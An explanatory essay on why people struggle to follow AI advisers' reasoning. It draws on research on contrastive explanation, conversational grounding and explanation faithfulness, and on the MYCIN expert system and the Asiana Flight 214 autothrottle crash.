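# Why AI reasoning is hard for people to follow: misunderstanding and inadequate explanation in shared decisions

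## What it takes to follow a machine's reasoning

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system, called an AI adviser, recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. People use this arrangement in the hope of complementary performance, a joint result better than either the person or the system achieves alone. For that, the person has to work out what the system is doing in each case and whether to accept its recommendation.

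In an invented example, Marta plans repairs for a town's water mains and can dig up only one stretch of pipe a week. Her software, trained on years of burst records, recommends a plastic pipe in Harbour Road, laid in 2006, with a risk score of 0.83. Marta would have picked the ninety-year-old iron main under Mill Street. She assumes that the software ranks pipes mostly by age, as she does, so she takes the recommendation for a data error. She digs in Mill Street and finds the iron sound. Nine days later the Harbour Road pipe bursts. Marta goes back through old recommendations, notices that high scores go with large swings in pressure at night, and stops reading the list as a ranking mostly by age.

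Misunderstandings between people and machines tend to follow the same steps as Marta's. The first is opacity, which in her case meant that she could not tell how the software had reached its score. She filled the gap with a mental model, a working picture of how a system behaves that a person uses to predict what it will do next. Her model was wrong and led her to a wrong decision. When person and machine both act, as a crew and an autopilot do, the result may instead be failed coordination. The last steps are detecting the misunderstanding and correcting it, which together are called repair. Detection is the step that fails most easily. If Harbour Road had held for another year, Marta would probably have concluded that the software was bad and that she had judged well.

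Her mistake was underreliance, which means rejecting a system's output when it is right. If a broken sensor had produced the high score and she had dug up Harbour Road because of it, that would have been overreliance, which means accepting an output when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines both by outcome. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object that outcomes are a poor measure of whether someone chose well. A person who is right 60% of the time and defers to a system that is right 99.999% of the time has chosen sensibly, even when the system errs. They would judge the choice by whether the person deferred to whichever party was more likely to be right. That standard seems fairer, but it requires estimating both parties' odds in each case, while scoring outcomes requires only the correct answers.

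### Where opacity comes from

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell traced opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, where a company or state agency keeps the workings of a system to itself. The second is technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill that most people affected by the system lack. The third is machine learning itself, because a learned model weighs many inputs at once in whatever combination fits the data, and that combination need not match any reasoning a person would use.

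The remedy depends on why Marta can't follow the model. If the supplier is hiding the method, a contract clause or an outside audit might help, and if she lacks the statistics, a course might. None of these helps much if the model combines four hundred readings per pipe through several million weights. The supplier's programmers could print every weight and still have no explanation of its result for Harbour Road that anyone could follow.

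Explanations are mainly an attempt to deal with that situation. An explanation is anything that designers or systems show a person to convey why a system produced an output, such as text, highlighted inputs, rules or examples. A recent form is reasoning text, which a reasoning model writes step by step before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) notes that such text often reads like a logical derivation but can leave out factors that affected the answer.

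Even a good explanation can become outdated. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that people will find it increasingly difficult to keep an accurate mental model of systems that continue to learn. Marta's conclusions about night-time pressure, for example, may no longer hold once the supplier retrains the software.

### What people want to be told

Much work on explanation in AI started from its designers' own sense of what makes a good explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) instead surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. Its best-known finding is that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller calls what happened the fact and the expected alternative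 the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she did not leave it shut, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door. "Because she was hot" answers only the first question. Being hot would explain opening the window just as well.

Explanations are also selective. An event has many causes, but people expect to hear only one or two. Which causes are relevant depends largely on what the person is comparing the event with. In Miller's example of a program that sorts pictures of arthropods, a full account of why an image counts as a beetle would mention legs, wings, eyes and the absence of a sting, but someone who asks why it is a beetle rather than a spider needs to hear only that it has six legs. Miller adds that citing causes works better than citing probabilities, and that explaining is social because the explainer fits the account to what the listener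 already seems to believe.

Marta was really asking, then, why Harbour Road rather than Mill Street. Suppose the software had listed its three weightiest inputs for Harbour Road as clay soil, heavy traffic and night-time pressure swings. If Mill Street has the same soil and traffic, those two inputs don't help answer her question. But the software would need the foil, Mill Street, to leave them out, and Marta never typed it in. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) proposes using the person's likely reasoning as the foil, which here would mean answering the assumption about age. The paper distinguishes this from a counterfactual explanation, which looks for the smallest change in the input that would have changed the output. For yes-or-no decisions, the two are hard to tell apart.

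Miller's evidence is about how people explain things to each other. Applying it to machines is an argument from analogy, though a reasonable one. Miller also allows that when the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may serve better than the true cause. A designer who took that advice would be working against Marta's interest in knowing when to say no.

### Common ground

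If explaining is social, it matters how two parties establish that an explanation has been understood. *Grounding in Communication*, by the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), gives the standard account. Partners in a task rely on common ground, meaning what they know and know that they share. They add to it through grounding, in which one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Alan's first attempt had not established what he was asking, so they needed a brief side exchange, or repair, which took a second or two.

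How much evidence of understanding people need depends on their purpose. They will repeat a telephone number back, for example, but only nod at a piece of gossip. They also try to minimise their combined effort, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. This explains why speakers blurt out a rough description and let the listener help to fix it, which would otherwise look lazy. It also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips, since a correction by the listener usually takes extra turns.

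Clark and Brennan list eleven kinds of effort in communication, which they call "costs", that vary with the medium. Speakers put effort into formulating and producing an utterance, listeners put effort into receiving and understanding it, and the two share the rest, including the effort of repair. An AI adviser upsets this balance because software can produce a page of explanation with almost no effort, while reading it adds to a person's cognitive load, the demand that a task places on attention and working memory. Researchers measure cognitive load by reaction times or with questionnaires such as NASA-TLX, on which people rate how demanding a task was. The National Academies committee borrows the word "soliloquies" for explanations that lay out a system's whole chain of reasoning whether or not the listener wants it.

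The acceptance phase is often missing entirely. Marta read the score of 0.83 and took it to be mostly about age, and nothing in the exchange could have revealed her misreading. If she had been talking with a colleague, a raised eyebrow would have been enough to reveal it. A program may not hold beliefs in the sense that common ground requires, but the account still helps explain why a misreading is hard to notice when all a person has is a score on a screen.

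### Four demands on an explanation

People who call an explanation good may mean that it is faithful to the machine's reasoning, that the reader understood it, that the reader can use it to check the answer, or that it improved the decision. An explanation can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, the quality of sounding right, and insist that people's ratings of explanations measure only plausibility. If the raters already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the model. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test is a proxy, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied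 Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

The proxies can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare several in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, including two that suit explanations that highlight inputs. Sufficiency measures how far the model's score falls when only the highlighted inputs are kept, and a small fall counts in the explanation's favour. Comprehensiveness measures the fall when those inputs are deleted, and a large fall is better. For example, two sensors in Harbour Road might record the same pressure swings, and the explanation might highlight only one. Keeping that sensor alone would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.81, a good result for sufficiency. Deleting it would lower the score only to 0.82, because the other sensor remains, and that is a poor result for comprehensiveness.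 Shanklin and colleagues prove that such measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the general idea of faithfulness leaves choices open, and that whoever runs the test has to justify those choices for the setting.

Forward simulation tests whether people have understood an explanation. They see an input and its explanation, without access to the model, and predict what the model will decide. But people can understand an answer without knowing whether it is right. In *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, written for the French data protection authority's research lab, Barot (2024) divides the overseer's job into making sense of an output and judging it. Marta can make sense of 0.83 by learning the scale and the danger threshold, but to propose 0.60 instead, she would in effect have to redo the calculation.

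An explanation is checkable if a person can use it to establish whether the answer is right with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. In Fok and Weld's example, an adviser claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, which anyone can trace. Checking still takes effort, which experimenters have measured with mazes and program code. Most explanations contain nothing a person can check in this way. Marta could read a faithful and perfectly clear note that the score was mainly due to night-time pressure, and still not know whether the pipe was about to burst. She could tell from a camera image of a cracked joint, even if the model had never used the image.

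The explanation in that last case can be checked, although it isn't faithful. Fok and Weld mention an example of the reverse, the printed weights of a large linear model, which show exactly how it reached its output but which no reader could use to verify the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to distrust answers that come with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers.

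The two papers reach different conclusions. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge mistakes one for the model's real reasoning. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than checkability, though they grant that faithful explanations may help people build a better mental model over time. Much of the disagreement goes away once we consider how often the person will use the system. Marta uses hers every week, so she has reason to want explanations that are both faithful and checkable.

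### Joint accuracy

Whether an explanation improved the decision is a matter of counting. Let p be the adviser's accuracy, the share of cases in which it recommends the right answer. The agreement rate, a, is the share of the adviser's correct answers that the person adopts. Error recovery, r, is the share of the adviser's wrong answers that the person replaces with the right one. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use both rates, and their data fit the formula that follows. If each case has one right answer, the joint accuracy A is

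A = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The person can end up right by accepting a correct recommendation or by correcting a wrong one. No case is of both kinds, so the two shares can be added. Rejecting a wrong answer is not enough to count towards r, because the person must also find the right one. If Marta rejects a bad recommendation but digs up another sound pipe, she has gained nothing. Rejecting a wrong answer guarantees the right one only on yes-or-no questions.

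Suppose Marta's software is right in 80 weeks out of 100. Without explanations, she adopts 60 of the 80 correct recommendations and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so a = 0.75, r = 0.50 and A = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.70. The supplier then adds a fluent explanatory paragraph to each recommendation, which Marta finds persuasive. She now adopts 68 of the correct recommendations but corrects only 2 of the wrong ones, so a = 0.85, r = 0.10 and A = 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. She still decides correctly in 70 weeks out of 100, but she now fails to adopt 12 correct recommendations, down from 20, and fails to correct 18 wrong ones, up from 10.

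How much a rise in a offsets a fall in r depends on p. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time, a one-point rise in a makes up for a four-point fall in r, so an explanation that only persuades can easily raise A. Fok and Weld suspect that some reported benefits of explanations are of this sort. Persuasion has a limit, though, because a person who accepts everything has a = 1 and r = 0, which makes A equal to p. Marta could have had her 80% by letting the software choose. To beat the adviser, she must correct more errors than she introduces, which means (1 − p)·r must exceed p·(1 − a). To show complementary performance, she must also beat her own unaided score.

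Knowing how often people follow a machine's advice is also not enough to tell how accurate their joint decisions will be. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an adviser that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be 100% if the person overrides only wrong answers, or as low as 33.3% if the person overrides only right ones.

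Fok and Weld give an extreme example in which an adviser helps sort images into a thousand classes and is right only one time in ten, but its explanations let the user tell perfectly when it is right. A user who is 80% accurate alone accepts the correct answers and works out the rest, reaching 82% accuracy (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82). A user who is 50% accurate alone reaches 55%.

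## MYCIN: when showing the program's rules was not enough

In 1972 physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised on which organisms might be causing a patient's infection and which drugs to give. The team worked with medical experts to write its medical knowledge as if-then rules. A physician could ask why the program needed a piece of information, and MYCIN would print the rule it was trying to apply. This design nearly guaranteed that the explanations were faithful, which is hard to establish for most later systems. MYCIN is therefore a good test of whether a faithful explanation is enough.

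### Reasoning backwards

MYCIN worked backward from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind a case of meningitis. It looked up the rules that led to conclusions about organisms and checked the conditions of each. If a condition had not yet been established, checking it became a new goal, and MYCIN looked up the rules for that. If no rule could help, MYCIN prompted the physician for the information.

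Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, reproduces a consultation in which this procedure led MYCIN to ask an odd-looking question, whether the patient, J. Smith, was a "compromised host" (someone with weakened defences against infection). The physician typed WHY, and MYCIN printed a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY produced a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids, drugs that dampen the immune response. The third WHY reached Rule 543, where the search had begun, which covers bacterial meningitis when there is only circumstantial evidence of the organism. If such a patient is receiving corticosteroids, the rule points to several bacteria, including *E. coli* with a weight of 0.4. The physician answered no to the original question, from which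 MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received corticosteroids and that Rule 543 did not apply.

The HOW command traced a fact back to its origin. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes a consultation in which the physician asked how MYCIN had established that an organism could live with or without oxygen, and MYCIN cited Rule 027. When the physician asked how it knew the result of a laboratory stain, MYCIN replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question the physician had answered.

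Both commands drew on a "history tree" that MYCIN built as it ran. Each node held a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and the reason any rule had failed. To turn a rule into English, MYCIN filled in templates for the sixty or so basic functions of the rule language. Because the text came from the same rule the program had run, nobody had to keep a separate explanation up to date. However, the explanation routines could not read the interpreter, the code that decided which rules to try and when, so the programmers had to build their own understanding of it into those routines.

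### The tetracycline rule

William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation commands as a doctoral student, later developed GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students from MYCIN's rules. He was surprised by how little the explanations could help a student, because reusing what was already there had looked simple.

Clancey's best-known example is a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, but neither fact was in the rule or anywhere else in MYCIN. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls writing an essay about this rule in April 1975, three months after joining the project. He knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

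A physician needs to know the reason for the rule to judge when to break it. If a child has an infection that could be fatal, discoloured teeth may be acceptable. Someone who knows only the rule has no basis for deciding whether to follow it. Clancey also describes cases in the San Francisco Bay Area of meningitis from *Coccidioides*, a fungus of California's San Joaquin Valley. Freak winds had carried the fungus there, so patients could catch it without visiting the valley. MYCIN could not have diagnosed these cases with its rules, but a physician who understood how people catch the disease could make sense of them.

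When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. The experts had not been withholding their reasons. Clancey suggests that the intermediate steps drop out of an expert's thinking because they hardly change from one patient to the next.

Putting the missing steps back raises the question of where to stop, since an explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already know. Most are content to hear that the drug discolours teeth, and nobody asks why that is undesirable. It often helps to give a more general idea. For example, one rule gives weights for four kinds of meningitis across five ranges of protein in the spinal fluid. An expert explained much more simply that a low value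 suggests a virus, and a high one suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. This fits Miller's finding that people expect a selection of causes, and it shows how much the right selection depends on the listener.

The weights were also easy to misread. Clancey explains that numbers like the 0.4 for *E. coli* generally combined likelihood with a judgement of costs and benefits, including how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who read 0.4 as a 40% chance would have misunderstood the program, even though 0.4 was the exact number it used.

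### Trace, justification and strategy

Clancey separates three things a person might want to know: the trace, which is the steps the program took; the justification, which is the reason a rule is sound; and the strategy, which is the plan that orders the steps. For the question about steroids, the trace is that Rule 543 has steroids among its conditions and draws a conclusion about the organism. The justification is that steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria normally found in the body can cause an infection. The strategy is to look for risk factors that would add unusual organisms to the list of suspects. MYCIN could print only the trace. Before each answer, it sensibly restated how it had interpreted the physician's WHY, but it could interpret WHY only as a question about which rule needed the fact and what that rule concluded.

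Some rules, such as the one that a male patient is not pregnant, need only a word or two of justification. Rules about causes need more. Clancey wrote a demonstration program that explained 40 meningitis rules by relating each to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and produces symptoms. The program explained a rule linking alcoholism to one bacterium by stating that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences. The reader still had to know that this bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat.

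The missing strategy could also mislead students. In one consultation MYCIN asked about surgery, then neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, and several other matters before it got to burns. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. It considered alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A student might mistake this order for a diagnostic plan.

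Within a rule, however, the order of the conditions was often deliberate. Rule 535 checks that the patient is over 17 before asking about alcoholism, to avoid a pointless question about a child. It also moves from the general to the specific, establishing that the infection is meningitis before asking whether it is bacterial. The rule language had no place for rule writers to record these reasons, so a student reading the trace could not tell which ordering was deliberate and which merely followed the rules' numbering. The student could therefore form a wrong mental model even though every line of the trace was true.

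Clancey's group later rebuilt the rules as NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately in general instructions, such as to pursue unusual causes if there are any. The group needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the old rules and conditions were for.

### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons

William Swartout met the same problem at MIT with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that helped physicians set doses of digitalis. The drug strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but a helpful dose is close to a toxic one. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) reports informal trials from the spring of 1979, in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, while others asked why its advice was reasonable or what one of its questions meant.

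The program could handle only the first kind. When a user asked why it was requesting the patient's calcium level, it listed its top goal of beginning therapy, the step of checking sensitivities, and its current check for sensitivity due to calcium. Its longer traces were full of bookkeeping. One showed the program adding a thyroid condition to its "reasons of reduction" and setting a factor to 0.67, but never plainly stated that the program would lower the dose.

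Swartout compares the program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder. The programmers had known the medical reasons, but the code ran without them. His system, XPLAIN, wrote the advisory program itself and recorded how it had done so. Its "domain model" held facts about causes, for example that low potassium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Its "domain principles" were general methods, such as reducing the dose of a drug if the patient has a condition that can cause the same dangerous effect as the drug. XPLAIN matched this principle against the facts, found that low potassium and high calcium both qualified, and wrote a check for each.

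When a user asked the resulting program why it was asking for the potassium level, it could use that record to explain that low potassium and digitalis both increase the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. When it then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter explanation and pointed out the parallel. It also left out the steps that the principles marked as bookkeeping. Swartout invites the reader to compare the old and new answers. The new ones are clearly easier to read, but that doesn't show that physicians made better decisions with them.

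These justifications were also faithful, because XPLAIN had derived the program from the same facts it cited, but those facts could still be wrong. The old advisor had treated advanced age and thyroid function as factors that make a patient more sensitive to digitalis, but Swartout came to think that they mainly slow the body's removal of the drug. A trace would have shown the old checks accurately without any hint of a mistake, whereas a physician who is given a reason can at least dispute it.

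XPLAIN did not address questions about what terms meant. One user, asked whether a patient's renal function was stable, did not know whether "stable" covered kidneys that were working badly but no worse than before. Swartout told the user that it did. Swartout (1983) notes in *XPLAIN* that a program could give such a clarification only if it modelled how the user's understanding of a term might differ from its own. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the two people made a repair in one short exchange, which neither program could have taken part in.

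### What physicians and auditors made of explanations

Physicians said they wanted explanations. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for a computer consultant on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain its decisions received the highest average rating, 1.42. Never making a wrong diagnosis averaged −0.45 and never making an error in treatment averaged −0.25, so on average these physicians did not consider perfection necessary, though opinions on both varied widely.

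The sample leaned towards people with an interest in the subject. Of the 146 respondents, 85 had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated physicians, 41% of the 149 surveyed. The respondents were also rating a general statement about explaining decisions, which would cover a printed rule as well as the reason behind it. Teach and Shortliffe recommend giving advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". The aim of being persuasive is worrying, because persuasive paragraphs led Marta to correct fewer of her software's errors.

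Ye and Johnson (1995) compared the kinds of explanation in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*. In a laboratory, 20 practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated auditing expert system that offered traces, justifications and strategies. The explanations made the system's advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications changed their attitudes most. This supports Clancey and Swartout's view that people want the reason behind a rule, although the sample was small.

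Greater acceptance does not establish that the auditors judged better. It could mean a higher agreement rate, lower error recovery, or both. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions are consequential and their correctness is hard to verify. In those fields, people would also be slowest to notice that a convincing justification had led them to accept a bad decision.

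Clancey became more sceptical of justifications. By 1993 he thought people could construct any number of them for or against a rule as circumstances changed, and that it would be more useful to record what had been wrong with the previous version. He also regretted treating the program as an all-knowing expert. If he were starting again, he would give MYCIN to medical students and challenge them to find cases in the clinic that it could not handle, and to explain why it failed.

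Those students would have had a large advantage over most people who now work with AI. Physicians had written MYCIN's rules in their own concepts, such as meningitis and alcoholism, and when a reason was missing, Clancey could look for it in medicine or ask the rule's author. Training fits a learned model's weights to data, so the model has no such rules to display and no author who chose each weight for a medical reason. A reasoning model's written steps may look like MYCIN's trace, but they may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

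## Asiana Flight 214: a crew that misread its automation

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck the seawall short of a runway at San Francisco, on a clear day with light winds. Three of the 307 people aboard died and 49 were seriously injured, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States. Cox, the NTSB's operations investigator, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation worked exactly as its designers intended. People had written the rules it followed, as they had for MYCIN, but the pilots had little more than a minute to realise that they had misunderstood the automation, while MYCIN's users had time to type WHY.

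The trainee captain flying the plane had 9,684 flight hours but had made only eight flights in a 777 (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). An experienced 777 captain, on his first flight as an instructor, sat beside him to monitor the approach. A third pilot watched from the seat behind.

### How the autothrottle stopped controlling speed

An autothrottle moves the levers that set engine thrust. In its speed mode, it adjusts thrust to keep the aircraft at the speed the pilots selected. In some of its other modes, the 777's autothrottle does not control speed.

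Albright's *case study asiana airlines 214* reproduces the Board's second-by-second account. Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. To descend faster, the trainee selected "flight level change", a mode that takes the aircraft up or down to the altitude the pilots have set. He had recently set it to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, so the autothrottle increased thrust for a climb.

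The trainee disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle 77 seconds before the aircraft hit the seawall. In flight level change mode, overriding the levers by hand switches the autothrottle to HOLD mode, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers. The levers would now stay at idle until someone moved them or changed the mode. Cox explains that Boeing created HOLD so that pilots could adjust thrust without first disconnecting the autothrottle.

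The trainee told investigators that he thought the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and that it would take over again once he let go of the levers. He also expected it to apply full thrust if the speed fell too low, much as a protection system did on the Airbus he used to fly. He said he was not confident that he understood the 777's automation and needed to study it more.

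The crew came close to fixing the problem by accident. Each pilot's display has a flight director, which shows guidance bars for steering the aircraft. With the autopilot off, switching off both flight directors would have reset the autothrottle to speed mode. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit on visual approaches of switching both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. This time the instructor switched off only the trainee's, so the autothrottle did not reset. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the Board's public meeting, notes that the 777 manuals did not mention this reset.

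When the mode changed, the word HOLD appeared in green at the top of each pilot's main display and stayed there, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. None of the three pilots remembered seeing it. The levers sat at idle for 70 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed on target, but thrust at idle and descent too fast |
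| 26 | 331 | 130 | Runway lights show the aircraft slightly low |
| 18 | 200 | about 120 | Instructor notices the low speed |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Caution chime sounds |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed; stall warning active |

Tests showed that the aircraft would probably have cleared the seawall if the crew had applied thrust when the chime sounded, but that four seconds later was too late. The instructor had taken about 17 seconds to notice the falling speed, and the trainee at least 24, according to William Bramble, one of the Board's investigators, in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, AeroSafety World.

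### Who misunderstood the autothrottle

In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014), the NTSB names the crew's errors as the probable cause of the crash. The crew mismanaged the descent, unintentionally turned off automatic speed control, monitored the airspeed poorly and were late to abandon the landing. The NTSB lists the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with inadequate descriptions of these systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. Other contributing factors were fatigue, poor communication, the trainee's preparation for visual approaches and the instructor's supervision. The NTSB attributes the loss of speed control to the trainee's "faulty mental model" and calls for simpler design and better training.

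Other pilots also misunderstood the autothrottle. Investigators described the trainee's sequence of actions, or a close variant of it, to four Asiana instructors and asked what the autothrottle would do. Two correctly answered that it would go into HOLD and stay there. One did not know, and one thought the levers would move forward again once the pilot released them. The question was in effect a forward simulation test, and two of the four instructors failed it.

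In 2010, the same behaviour alarmed a US government test pilot with 500 hours in the 777, who was testing a Boeing 787 with nearly identical logic. Boeing then added clearer guidance to the 787's manuals but not to the 777's. Robert Sumwalt, a Board member who filed a partial dissent, cites this as evidence that the misunderstanding was common. Writing for Informa Markets in 2023, he adds that experienced pilots called it the "FLCH trap", after the label for flight level change. Four years after the crash, he asked the captain of a United Airlines 777 about the behaviour, and the captain answered incorrectly.

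Sources disagree about what the trainee had been told. According to Sumwalt's article, neither Boeing's manuals nor Asiana's training mentioned the problem. But Asiana's chief 777 pilot told investigators that the manual did cover it, and Cox calls the manual "less than clear". One ground instructor had run into HOLD himself and warned his students, and two pilots from the trainee's class remembered the warning, according to UPI's news report *NTSB* (2013). However, the instructor called the behaviour an "anomaly", although it was part of the design, and nobody added his warning to the company's manuals. The Board's phrase "inadequately described" seems the fairest summary.

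A demonstration in the simulator probably made matters worse. If pilots disconnect the autothrottle completely and the speed falls too low, it switches itself back on, a feature known as "wakeup". Instructors showed this to the trainee, who said he was "astonished". They did not show him that wakeup failed when the autothrottle was still connected but in HOLD. A pilot who had switched the system off therefore had more protection than one who had left it on in HOLD. The demonstration was accurate, but it encouraged him to believe that the automation would always prevent the speed from falling too far, much as MYCIN's accurate traces could mislead students.

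Cox finds it harder to excuse the crew's slow response. Whatever they believed about the autothrottle, they could see the runway and had several signs that they were low and slow. If they had pushed the levers to the normal setting at 500 feet, the landing would have been ordinary. He links their inaction partly to Asiana's policy of using as much automation as possible. One simulator instructor told investigators that flying manually was a "big scare for everybody". The two explanations can both be right, since the false belief explains why the speed began to fall unnoticed and a lack of practice at flying manually helps explain why the crew were slow to take over.

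### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Twenty years before the crash, Sarter and Woods (1993) found similar gaps in pilots' knowledge of the flight management system, which can fly an airliner along a programmed route. In their report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, they define a mode error as an action that suits one mode but is carried out while the machine is in another. It starts with mode confusion, when a pilot loses track of the mode or of what it does. Older devices changed mode only when someone operated them, but cockpit automation can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or nears a safety limit, so a pilot can lose track without touching anything.

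The result is often an automation surprise, which Barshi defines as automation behaving in a way its supervisor did not expect. Automation can also surprise its supervisor by doing nothing, as it did on Flight 214.

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times the automation had surprised them, and 135 replied. In one case, a crew waited for their aircraft to begin a programmed descent, but it stayed level because they had not updated an altitude entered earlier. Its speed dropped from 280 to 190 knots before they intervened. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded. Because only 15% of the pilots replied, the survey cannot establish how common such events were, though the replies resembled those in an earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots. In that survey, about 55% of pilots with over a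 year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them.

The researchers then put 20 airline pilots through a one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco on a training simulator. Fourteen had flown automated airliners for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks well. Just before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the thrust levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen of the 20 left out that step, and one of the four who included it could not explain why it was necessary.

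Only five pilots correctly predicted both main mode messages that would appear during take-off. When the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the guidance had disappeared. "I never knew that I did not know this," one pilot commented afterwards. Experience did not remove these gaps in their knowledge, partly because routine flights seldom exposed them.

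The experimenters asked the pilots about the abandoned take-off aloud, so the study does not show what they would have done during a real one. The experimenters had also told them not to hurry with the controls. A pilot who omits a step when calmly asked is unlikely to remember it in a real emergency, with less time to think.

Sarter and Woods also discuss an airliner that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. When the pilot selected a lower altitude, the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, so the selection also switched on a descent mode that set the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover. As at San Francisco, an ordinary input had an extra effect because of a setting the pilot had lost track of.

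### Repair at the busiest moment

Sarter and Woods argue that poorly designed automation adds the most work when people are already busy. During cruise, the system needs little attention and the crew have plenty of time to work out what it is doing. On approach, modes change quickly while the crew are also slowing the aircraft, setting flaps and talking to controllers.

Flight 214 was too high and too fast five miles from the runway, so the crew had to lose height and speed together, and tasks they could have done earlier piled up. When the trainee selected flight level change, the instructor was busy with the flaps. Asiana's procedures required the trainee to announce the new mode, but he did not. The crew later had to prompt the tower for landing clearance, and the instructor was running through a checklist as they neared 500 feet. Looking for the cause of the falling airspeed would have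 taken attention away from other urgent tasks.

The crew also had no particular reason to check the airspeed, because they believed that the autothrottle was controlling it. Bramble explains that people direct their gaze according to what they expect to find. The crew therefore checked the speed less often and missed the evidence that they were wrong. The trainee had also not adjusted the aircraft's trim, a setting that relieves the force on the control column. He was already pulling back with 15 to 20 pounds of force, so the few extra pounds he needed as the aircraft slowed were hard to feel.

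The instructor noticed that something was wrong but did not get this across to the trainee. About 16 seconds before impact he announced, "it's low", and the trainee answered, "yeah". Lacagnina's account suggests that the trainee thought he meant height. The trainee pulled back on the column, which raised the nose and slowed the aircraft further. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the "yeah" accepted the remark without adding to their common ground, because it did not establish what was low. A follow-up question would normally take a second or two, but they had only about five seconds left in which they could still avoid the crash.

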